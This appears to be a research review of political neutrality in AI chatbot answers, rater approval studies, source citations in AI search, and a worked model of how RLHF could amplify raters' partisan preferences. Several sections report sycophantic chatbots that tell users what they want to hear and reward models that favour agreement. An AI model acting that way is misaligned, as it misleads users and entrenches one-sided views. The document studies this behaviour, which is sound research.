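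The largest of these experiments tests a definition of political neutrality from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). The paper proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an AI answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, a standard it calls maximum equal approval.

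Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define maximum equal approval more exactly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. On gun laws, for example, s₁ is an answer's average approval among people who want stricter laws, and s₂ is its average approval among people who don't. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|.

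The definition needs both parts. A developer who looked only for the smallest gap might pick an answer that both sides disliked equally, such as a refusal to discuss guns. Accepting any answer on the frontier might lead the developer to pick a one-sided answer, such as the one gun-control supporters like best.

Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, as it is for a mediator in a conflict. They also appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose fair rules without knowing which position they will end up in. Critics object that treating two sides alike can preserve an imbalance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives the smaller side more weight than its numbers would.

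A more basic objection is that people can approve of false answers. The study avoids most of this problem by asking about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues expect each side's objections to misleading arguments to push answers toward accuracy, but they leave this untested. Their results apply less directly to partly factual questions, such as whether background checks save lives, than to questions of value, such as whether the government should put gun rights first.

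### How 7,434 people rated the answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including gun control, abortion and deportation. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. Five chatbots (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) each wrote a default answer to every question, in about 150 words and with no instructions about politics.

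GPT-5.4 also wrote three answers to each question. Two argued for opposite sides and stated their arguments as facts. The third, the balanced answer, gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs. That made eight answers to each of 200 questions, or 1,600 in total.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Participants stated their own position on four of the issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They said how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

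The table gives the average approval from people on the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 of 20 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
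| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |

A small gap between the two sides' ratings isn't enough to judge an answer by. For example, the two sides liked Grok's default answers almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more.

People rated answers on their own side higher than answers on the other side, by about 27% of the scale. This gap is somewhat larger than the 20% penalty for uncongenial names on NewsLens, but these answers also made opposite arguments.

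Answers that matched the rater's side had a much smaller advantage over a balanced answer, at 0.06 for both liberals and conservatives. An evenly divided pool of raters would therefore give the balanced answer the highest average. If a share x of the pool is liberal, the liberal answer averages 0.75x + 0.47(1 − x) and the balanced answer averages 0.69x + 0.68(1 − x). The liberal answer scores higher only if x is above 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. The conservative answer likewise needs a pool that is about 78% conservative to outscore the balanced one.

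Reward models usually learn from choices between answers, though, and a choice doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. If every rater picked their own side's answer over the balanced one, the liberal answer would win with a bare majority of liberal raters. The experiment can't show how many raters would do this, because each participant saw only one answer per issue.

Asking participants about fairness instead of approval doesn't remove partisan bias from their ratings. They rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced ones, with a difference of 2% or less. The people who read the evening news scripts likewise saw less bias in stories that agreed with their views.

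### When a second side costs approval

The balanced answers did well on average, but on some issues one side strongly preferred answers that gave only its own arguments. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for conservative ones. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for balanced answers than for liberal ones.

Stray and colleagues conclude that these people disapproved of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave both sides equal space. That is plausible, but equal space doesn't guarantee equally strong arguments. Balanced answers also had less room for each side's case than one-sided answers did, so they may have left out arguments some raters cared about.

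Some participants' comments support the explanation. One person who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". Another objected to a default answer from Claude for calling the opposing view of birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend", so some people do penalize an answer for dismissing a side.

Few people strongly disliked the balanced answers. Ratings averaged 0.25 or less across all the statements for 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments and found complaints about false balance in 10% of comments from people who disliked a balanced answer and 6% from those who disliked a default answer.

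The experiment doesn't show how raters respond to cited sources, because the researchers didn't vary them. The instructions to the chatbots didn't ask for sources, and a one-sided answer on birthright citizenship that the researchers reproduce contains none. Among people who disliked an answer, 10% to 12% complained about missing evidence or citations and 1% or 2% about biased or unreliable sourcing, so a few answers may have mentioned sources. The effects the researchers measured come mainly from the position an answer took.

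### Which way people think chatbots lean

The default answers of four of the five chatbots got higher approval from the liberal side, with the largest gap for GPT (0.72 against 0.60). Another large study, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked people directly about political slant. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the study collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, or 18 each. Participants compared pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics.

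Participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and they saw one widely used model that way on 24 of the 30 topics. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a leftward lean in nearly all the models' answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), people didn't know which model had written each answer, and they rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

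Members of both parties agreed that nearly all the models favored Democrats. Hostile media perception can't explain this by itself, because it would lead Democrats to see a slant toward Republicans. This agreement is better evidence of a real lean than complaints from one party would be. It still doesn't show that the answers were inaccurate, because an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts are unfavorable to one party.

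Westwood and his colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Like the balanced answers in the other study, these pleased people who had liked the default answers least. A developer might therefore gain more approval from conservatives by reducing a model's political lean than by having it argue the conservative side.

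Which side prefers the answers also depends on the issue. Stray and colleagues found that most default answers on school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, were more popular with the conservative side. Grok's answers got more approval from liberals on abortion and from conservatives on deportation.

A rater's party also doesn't reliably show which side they take on a given issue. Most participants in that study took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the overall left-right divide. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still get a pool that leans to one side on a particular question.

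### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that don't

The studies of slant used single answers, but users often rate a chatbot after a conversation in which it has responded to their opinions. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged their beliefs, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones more often.

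They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, even though those chatbots gave a one-sided selection of facts. They saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, which may have been right if those chatbots argued only one side. Raters who are asked to mark down biased answers might therefore do so mainly when the bias is against their own views.

According to the preprint's abstract, brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. One-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes, while the chatbot's validation of the user accounted for people's enjoyment.

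People also prefer agreement outside politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested advice on personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either endorsed their behavior or sided with the Reddit users. In another, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

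Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This preference doesn't depend on party loyalty, so people may rate congenial political answers higher partly because they enjoy hearing that they are right.

The reward for agreement may have a ceiling. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of the same language model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one version was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. In one set of tests, the objective version agreed with a user's stated opinion 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would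 agree about half the time.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policies with one version of the chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline on respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline may already have agreed with people often enough to get most of the increase in ratings that agreement brings, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

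People liked the objective version least, but it best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, the objective version got 81.9% correct, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants had discussed different questions, so the study shows that approval ratings from one kind of conversation can favor a chatbot that performs worse in another, but not that people chose a falsehood over a truth.

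Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement itself matters. In their experiment with imagined disputes, the effects of sycophancy persisted whether the response sounded human or machine-like. But a machine-like tone isn't the same as a blunt one, so tone could still partly explain the lower ratings in the policy discussions.

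Raters might learn to value accuracy if they found out when a chatbot had misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with chatbots that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

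These figures measure persuasion, not approval, and the questions were not political. They are still relevant to contested topics, where raters rarely get feedback that both sides would accept as correct. For example, after Democratic and Republican raters judge an answer about background checks, no one tells them how many deaths the checks prevent.

### Warnings about a chatbot's politics

People's beliefs about a chatbot's politics can affect how they judge it, even before it says anything. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind without saying anything untrue.

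Beforehand, some people saw a blank screen, and others read that AI companies try to correct biases in their systems, without mention of a party. Others read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the opposing party's sources. A stronger version of this warning also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with a politician from that party.

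Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger warning, a 28% smaller change (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). In the blank-screen group, 34.4% completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% in the stronger-warning group. The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Both warnings had significantly more effect than the message about bias that named no party, so the claim that the chatbot favored the other side had an effect beyond the mention of bias.

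The stronger warning lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. The effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who read this warning wrote more and argued more, much as Edwards and Smith's participants thought of more objections to arguments they disliked.

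Raters who mark down a chatbot after such a warning aren't necessarily biased, since skewed training data would be a good reason for caution. But the warning could also lower the scores of accurate answers. This matters most when raters know which company's chatbot they are using. In anonymous comparisons such as those on Search Arena, they can infer a political side only from the text and its citations.

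### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

He and colleagues built fact-checking chatbots, and people's politics seemed to affect which one they chose more than how much they believed it. In the second experiment, 293 people could choose the left-leaning or the right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

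Conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot got somewhat less accurate verdicts. Across the two experiments, it correctly labeled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning chatbot. People tended to follow a chatbot's verdict even when it was wrong. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

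Before people chose a chatbot, He and colleagues told them which five outlets each one would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Because each chatbot also expressed the matching viewpoint, people who chose the one that shared their views may have wanted it to agree with them or to cite outlets they trusted. To separate those motives, researchers would have to keep an answer's position the same and change only the sources it cites.

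## Whether raters reward the outlets an AI answer cites

Search Arena's users voted on thousands of pairs of answers that cited different websites, and Miroyan and colleagues released the votes along with the web addresses. Researchers can therefore check whether people tended to choose answers that cited particular kinds of outlet. But the chatbots chose their own sources, so the site never varied the citations while keeping the answer the same.

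### Types of source in the Search Arena votes

Miroyan and colleagues grouped the cited websites into categories, such as social media, Wikipedia and US news, and estimated how each category related to winning, controlling for the total number of citations. Answers did slightly better if they cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (a coefficient of 0.073), community sites such as Substack (0.061) or social media such as TikTok (0.057). Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071).

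These effects are small. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer one unit ahead on a measure with a coefficient of 0.073 would win about 52% of the time. An answer one unit ahead on length (coefficient 0.334) would win about 58% of the time.

The preferences may have little to do with credibility. Miroyan and colleagues read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that its articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events. In one case, an answer about sports news that cited Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports pages.

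This analysis couldn't have detected partisan preferences among news outlets, because it grouped CNN and The New York Times with Fox News and Breitbart as US news. A Democrat who always chose CNN and a Republican who always chose Fox would both count as preferring US news.

Voters didn't clearly penalize bad citations either. Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations were positively associated with voter preference, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with it. Many of the irrelevant citations were nearly relevant, such as a page on a related subject or a source that supported slightly less than the answer claimed, so a voter would have had to read closely to notice the problem.

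### Votes and the politics of cited outlets

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used the same data to test whether an outlet's politics or quality affected the votes. News outlets received 32,865 of the 366,087 citations, or 9%.

Yang scored each outlet's political lean using the accounts of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose voter registrations were known. The score runs from −1, for outlets that mainly Democrats shared, to +1, for outlets that mainly Republicans shared. Yang classed outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. For quality, he used a combined score from several rating organizations.

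| Provider | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The paper lists the center shares for Google and Perplexity in the opposite order, probably by mistake, because each provider's three shares add up to about 100% only in the order used here.

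Yang then analyzed the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news outlet and the voter picked a winner. The political lean and quality of the cited outlets did not significantly predict the vote, nor did the share of citations that went to news. Longer answers still tended to win.

Yang suggests that people may not look closely at which sources an answer cites, as long as it cites some. The result is evidence against the idea that most voters strongly prefer left-leaning outlets to center ones, but it is much weaker evidence about partisan raters.

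### How partisan preferences could go unnoticed

Voters rarely had the chance to reward or punish a right-leaning outlet. Such outlets would have received fewer than 400 of the 32,865 news citations even at Perplexity's rate, the highest of the three. If 50 of the 1,534 pairs set a right-leaning outlet against another kind, the margin of error on the win rate in those pairs would be about ±14 percentage points, so only a very large preference would be detectable.

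The center category also includes outlets that divide the parties. Yang's scale counts CNN, The New York Times and Reuters as center, so an answer that cited CNN instead of Reuters would have the same lean in his analysis, although Democrats trust CNN far more than Republicans do.

Most of the questions weren't political. The largest topics among the English ones were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). A Republican who distrusts CNN on guns may not mind it as a source on laptops.

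Search Arena also didn't record voters' politics. Users didn't have to log in, and the researchers knew little about them beyond their country. Only 18.7% were in the United States, and 9.9% were in Russia. Yang therefore had to estimate a single preference for everyone, which lets opposite preferences cancel out.

Suppose Democrats choose an answer that cites a left-leaning outlet over one that cites a right-leaning outlet 65% of the time, and Republicans do so 35% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms, the left-leaning citation is worth +0.62 to Democrats and −0.62 to Republicans. These are the results for different groups of voters:

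| Voters | Share choosing the answer that cites the left-leaning outlet |
|---|---|
| Democrats only | 65% |
| Republicans only | 35% |
| Half Democrats, half Republicans | 50% |
| 60% Democrats, 40% Republicans | 53% |
| The previous group casts 18.7% of votes, and people with no preference cast the rest | 50.6% |

With two groups of equal size, the pooled estimate is exactly zero. An unequal split leaves a small effect, but foreign voters with no stake in American politics would reduce it to 0.6 points. With 1,534 comparisons, the margin of error would be about ±2.5 points even if every pair offered this choice.

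The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knows why they asked the question.

### Adding references to the same answer

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by keeping the text the same. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine searches, including "Will increased gun control lead to more or less crime?" Some people saw the answers with clickable references and others saw the same words without them. Everyone rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

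In Li and Aral's study, adding references raised trust by 0.091 points, about 1.5% of the scale. That is much smaller than the penalty for naming an uncongenial publisher in the 2020 NewsLens trial. The comparison is rough, because NewsLens changed what people knew about an article's publisher, while Li and Aral added links to a text that people already knew came from an AI.

Li and Aral also tested invalid references. In seven of the nine searches, they replaced one link in some people's answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references, but Li and Aral found no evidence that people noticed the bad ones.

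The other links in each answer still worked, so the test shows that people overlooked one bad reference but doesn't show whether they would trust an answer with only bad ones. The result for irrelevant pages comes from just two searches, and its margin of error, about ±0.13 points, is larger than the whole benefit of having references.

Unlike Search Arena, this experiment recorded people's politics. References raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. But Li and Aral used whatever sources Google had cited, so we can't tell whether Democrats trust references more in general or liked these particular outlets better. References raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs that AI might replace, but didn't significantly raise it for gun control, the topic on which people trusted the information least.

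### Which outlets AI systems cite

If raters had pushed AI systems toward the outlets they like, the systems' citations might lean toward one political side, and several audits have found such a lean. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to ordinary Google and Bing search. They scored the cited websites from −10 (left) to +10 (right) using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

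The average score was below zero for all six AI systems and for Google and Bing. About 6.4% of the websites Gemini cited were on the far left. Grok had the lowest share of neutral responses, at 16%, but a response counted as neutral only if its average score was exactly zero. That is a strict standard, and the share doesn't show which way the other responses leaned.

The lean also appears on political questions. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked language models to judge thousands of claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already checked. They report that the sources cited by models with web search leaned strongly liberal.

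The political lean of the outlets can differ from that of the content. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted which parties, politicians and issues appeared in results before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", on four search engines, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT.

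In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters (62% with the economy excluded), while the other search engines were more balanced. These results are compatible with the left lean found in audits of outlets, because a left-leaning newspaper that runs many critical stories about a radical-right party would add to both that lean and the count of radical-right mentions.

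Neither kind of audit shows that raters caused a lean, because AI systems often find their sources through ordinary search engines, which also lean left. An audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, which Yang summarizes, found that an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

Damião and colleagues point out that many widely trusted American outlets count as left-leaning, which makes it hard to tell whether a lean comes from the algorithm or from the news available to it. Yang's lean scores depend on who shares an outlet, so if Democrats share the highest-rated newspapers more often than Republicans do, a system that selected only for quality would still appear to lean left.

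Companies' own choices also affect citations. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters, while no outlet got more than 4.3% from Google's models or 3.2% from Perplexity's. The language models themselves may also be biased toward certain outlets. Yang says his data can't separate the effects of the language model, the search system and the step that selects citations.

Raters could still have influenced which outlets the answers cited. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's description of its AI answers, which mentions a quality evaluation with input from human raters. To isolate the raters' influence, a developer would need to give a model the same search results before and after training on human ratings, then compare which outlets it cited.

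### Changing only the cited outlet

Search Arena didn't record voters' politics, and Li and Aral didn't vary the outlets, so neither dataset can show whether raters favor their own side's outlets.

Researchers could test this directly by swapping the source labels on AI answers, as they have done in studies of news readers. They could write two answers about background checks with the same conclusion and length but slightly different wording. Both would report a finding that CNN and Fox News had each covered, so either citation would be accurate. The researchers would randomly assign CNN to one answer and Fox to the other, and raters would choose between them as they do when training a reward model.

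The researchers would ask beforehand about raters' party and, separately, their views on gun control. They could then add raters' politics to the Bradley–Terry model:

d = a + b·x + c·p·x

Here d is the difference between the two answers' scores, and a is any advantage from the first answer's wording. The outlet term x is +1 if the first answer cites Fox and the second cites CNN, and −1 if the citations are swapped. The party term p is +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. The coefficient b is the preference for Fox that both parties share, and c is the preference that depends on party. In the earlier example with equal groups, b is 0 and c is 0.62. A model without the last term, like Yang's, can estimate b but not c.

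Some pairs of answers should argue for background checks, some against them, and some should give both sides. Raters might overlook the other side's outlet when they like the conclusion, or object to it only when they also dislike the conclusion. Other pairs should compare an answer that cites each outlet with one whose source is unnamed, to show whether raters reward their own side's outlet or punish the other side's. The researchers should also record clicks and ask raters afterwards which outlets the answers cited, because finding no effect would mean little if raters never noticed the names.

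Raters who saw several pairs of answers that differed only in whether they cited CNN or Fox would probably guess the study's purpose, so most of the pairs each rater sees should be about something else. If 55% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats chose the answer citing Fox, researchers would need about 390 independent choices from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the figures were 52% and 48%, they would need about 2,450.

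## How a reward model could learn to cite sources its raters like

Raters' preference for congenial outlets could be too weak to show up in a few thousand votes and still have a large effect on what a chatbot cites. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, not to match the proportions of raters' choices. If answers that cite a congenial outlet score even slightly higher, the chatbot can learn to cite that outlet much more often.

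The calculation below shows how this could happen. It is a model with invented numbers, not a finding about any real chatbot.

### From a rater's preference to a chatbot's citations

Suppose a chatbot can support the same claim about background checks by citing either of two outlets. Raters on side A prefer outlet A, and raters on side B prefer outlet B. The two answers are otherwise equal, and each rater adds 0.4 to the hidden score of the one that cites their preferred outlet. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters on side A choose outlet A's answer 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 60% of the time, and raters on side B choose it 40% of the time.

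If 70% of the raters are on side A, the answer that cites outlet A wins about 54% of the comparisons:

0.7 × 0.599 + 0.3 × 0.401 ≈ 0.539

A reward model that doesn't know who is rating has to account for all these choices with one score per answer. It fits them best by giving outlet A's answer a bonus, b, that reproduces the 54%:

b = ln(0.539 / 0.461) ≈ 0.16

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same kind of averaging to argue that stressed raters could distort a reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Errors that differ in direction cancel out as ratings accumulate, but an error that most raters share does not. In this example, more ratings from the same pool would only make the estimate of 0.16 more precise.

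The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known formula for the ideal result of such training. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight on the score relative to the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the two answers differ only in their outlets, and the chatbot cited outlet A with probability p before training, it now does so with probability

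p·e^(βb) / (p·e^(βb) + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and β is 10, then e^(βb) is about 4.87, and the chatbot cites outlet A 4.87 / 5.87 ≈ 83% of the time. Other pools and weights give these results:

| Raters on side A | Learned bonus for outlet A | Share citing outlet A, weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 52% | 56% | 69% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 54% | 62% | 83% |
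| 100% | 0.40 | 60% | 77% | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the chatbot cites outlet A as often as raters chose it. Higher weights exaggerate the preference. With a weight of 10 and a 70-30 pool, the chatbot cites outlet A 83% of the time, although even the raters on side A chose it only 60% of the time.

Picking the best of many answers exaggerates the preference less in this example. The WebGPT team chose the best of 64 answers. Doing that here would raise outlet A's share from 50% to about 59%, if the scores of the chatbot's answers also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of one point.

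### What could weaken the effect

The effect would be much smaller for an outlet that the chatbot rarely cited at first. From a starting share of 1%, the same bonus and weight would raise outlet A's share only to 4.7%. Right-leaning outlets got about 1% or less of the news citations in the Search Arena data, so raters who liked them might barely change the totals.

Raters also care how well a story supports the claim. Suppose outlet B's story supports it better, and raters on both sides add 0.2 to the score of the answer that cites that story. This outweighs outlet A's bonus of 0.16, so the chatbot cites outlet A only 40% of the time.

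A four-point advantage is also hard to learn from a small dataset. A statistician would need about 1,250 comparisons between the two outlets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% win rate from an even split. Yang, who found no significant effect of outlets' politics on votes, had only 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited any news. A reward model might need fewer examples of each outlet, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a lot of text about the news. If raters favor answers that cite CNN, the reward model might also give higher scores to answers that cite MSNBC.

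Real training only approximates the formula, which assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues warn that the limits of real systems could change how much training amplifies a preference.

### When users rate their own answers

If the pool has equal numbers of raters on each side and the two sides' preferences are equally strong, they cancel out and the reward model learns no bonus. If raters on side A added 0.5 for a congenial outlet and raters on side B added 0.3, a balanced pool would still give outlet A a bonus of about 0.10, and a chatbot trained with a weight of 10 would cite outlet A 72% of the time.

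Balancing the rater pool also can't stop a reward model from learning to match outlets to users. A reward model scores an answer together with the prompt, and a prompt often shows which side the user is on. Someone who asks "How do I stop the government from taking my guns?" probably opposes stricter gun laws. On sites such as Search Arena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. The reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that cite the outlets favored by the user's side.

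For prompts from side A, every rater is on side A, so the answer citing outlet A wins 60% of the time and the reward model learns the full bonus of 0.4. With a weight of 10, the odds of citing outlet A are e^4 ≈ 54.6 to 1, so the chatbot cites it 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 98% of the time. It cites outlet B just as often for users on side B. If the two sides ask equally many questions, each outlet gets half of all citations, so an audit that only counted citations would show no imbalance.

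It is harder to tell a user's side from most prompts than from the one about guns. If only 70% of users whose prompts look like side A's are on side A, the arithmetic is the same as for the 70-30 pool. The reward model learns a bonus of 0.16 for citing outlet A on those prompts, and the chatbot cites it 83% of the time there.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work in a similar way. They conjecture, but did not test, that reward models will favor agreement more strongly when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will prefer an answer that confirms it.

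### Names, conclusions and searches

The calculation assumes that the outlet's name itself earns the bonus. That is possible in a system like WebGPT, whose reward model received the domain name of each reference.

A reward model could also skew citations without learning anything about outlets' names. Stray and colleagues found that people approve much more of answers that argue for their own side. If most raters favor stricter gun laws, training could lead a chatbot to argue for those laws more often, and its answers would then cite the outlets that publish supporting stories. Tone could also skew citations if raters like a style that certain outlets share and the chatbot picks up that style from the passages it quotes.

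A chatbot that runs its own searches could also learn to look for evidence its raters like. Suppose its answers score higher when it searches for "lives saved by background checks" than when it searches for "background checks evidence". If developers train the search steps on the final answer's score, the chatbot will use the first kind of search more often. Users would then see only part of the evidence, even if every page it cites is accurate and every outlet reliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy as a sampling problem.

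### How much raters reward agreement

We don't know whether real raters reward congenial outlets by anywhere near 0.4. The closest evidence comes from several sets of ratings in which researchers measured how much raters reward answers that agree with the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. They also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

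No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24. If citing a congenial outlet added that much, a chatbot trained with a weight of 10 on ratings from the 70-30 pool would cite outlet A 72% of the time instead of 83%. If users rated their own answers, the figure would be 92% instead of 98%.

A more recent study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with claims made by the user:

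| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworker data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% figures are close to the 60% in the worked example, but the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways, and the user was often right. In the first two datasets, raters preferred agreement with valid factual claims by about 14 points. They also preferred agreement on contested moral questions, by 14.7 points in Anthropic's data and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena. The gap on those questions was only 3.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

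Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, what examples they see and what they are told to judge. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions and raters, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture about users who rate answers to their own questions.

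### Whether training amplifies it

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts in which the user stated a false belief or challenged a correct answer. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers higher scores on average.

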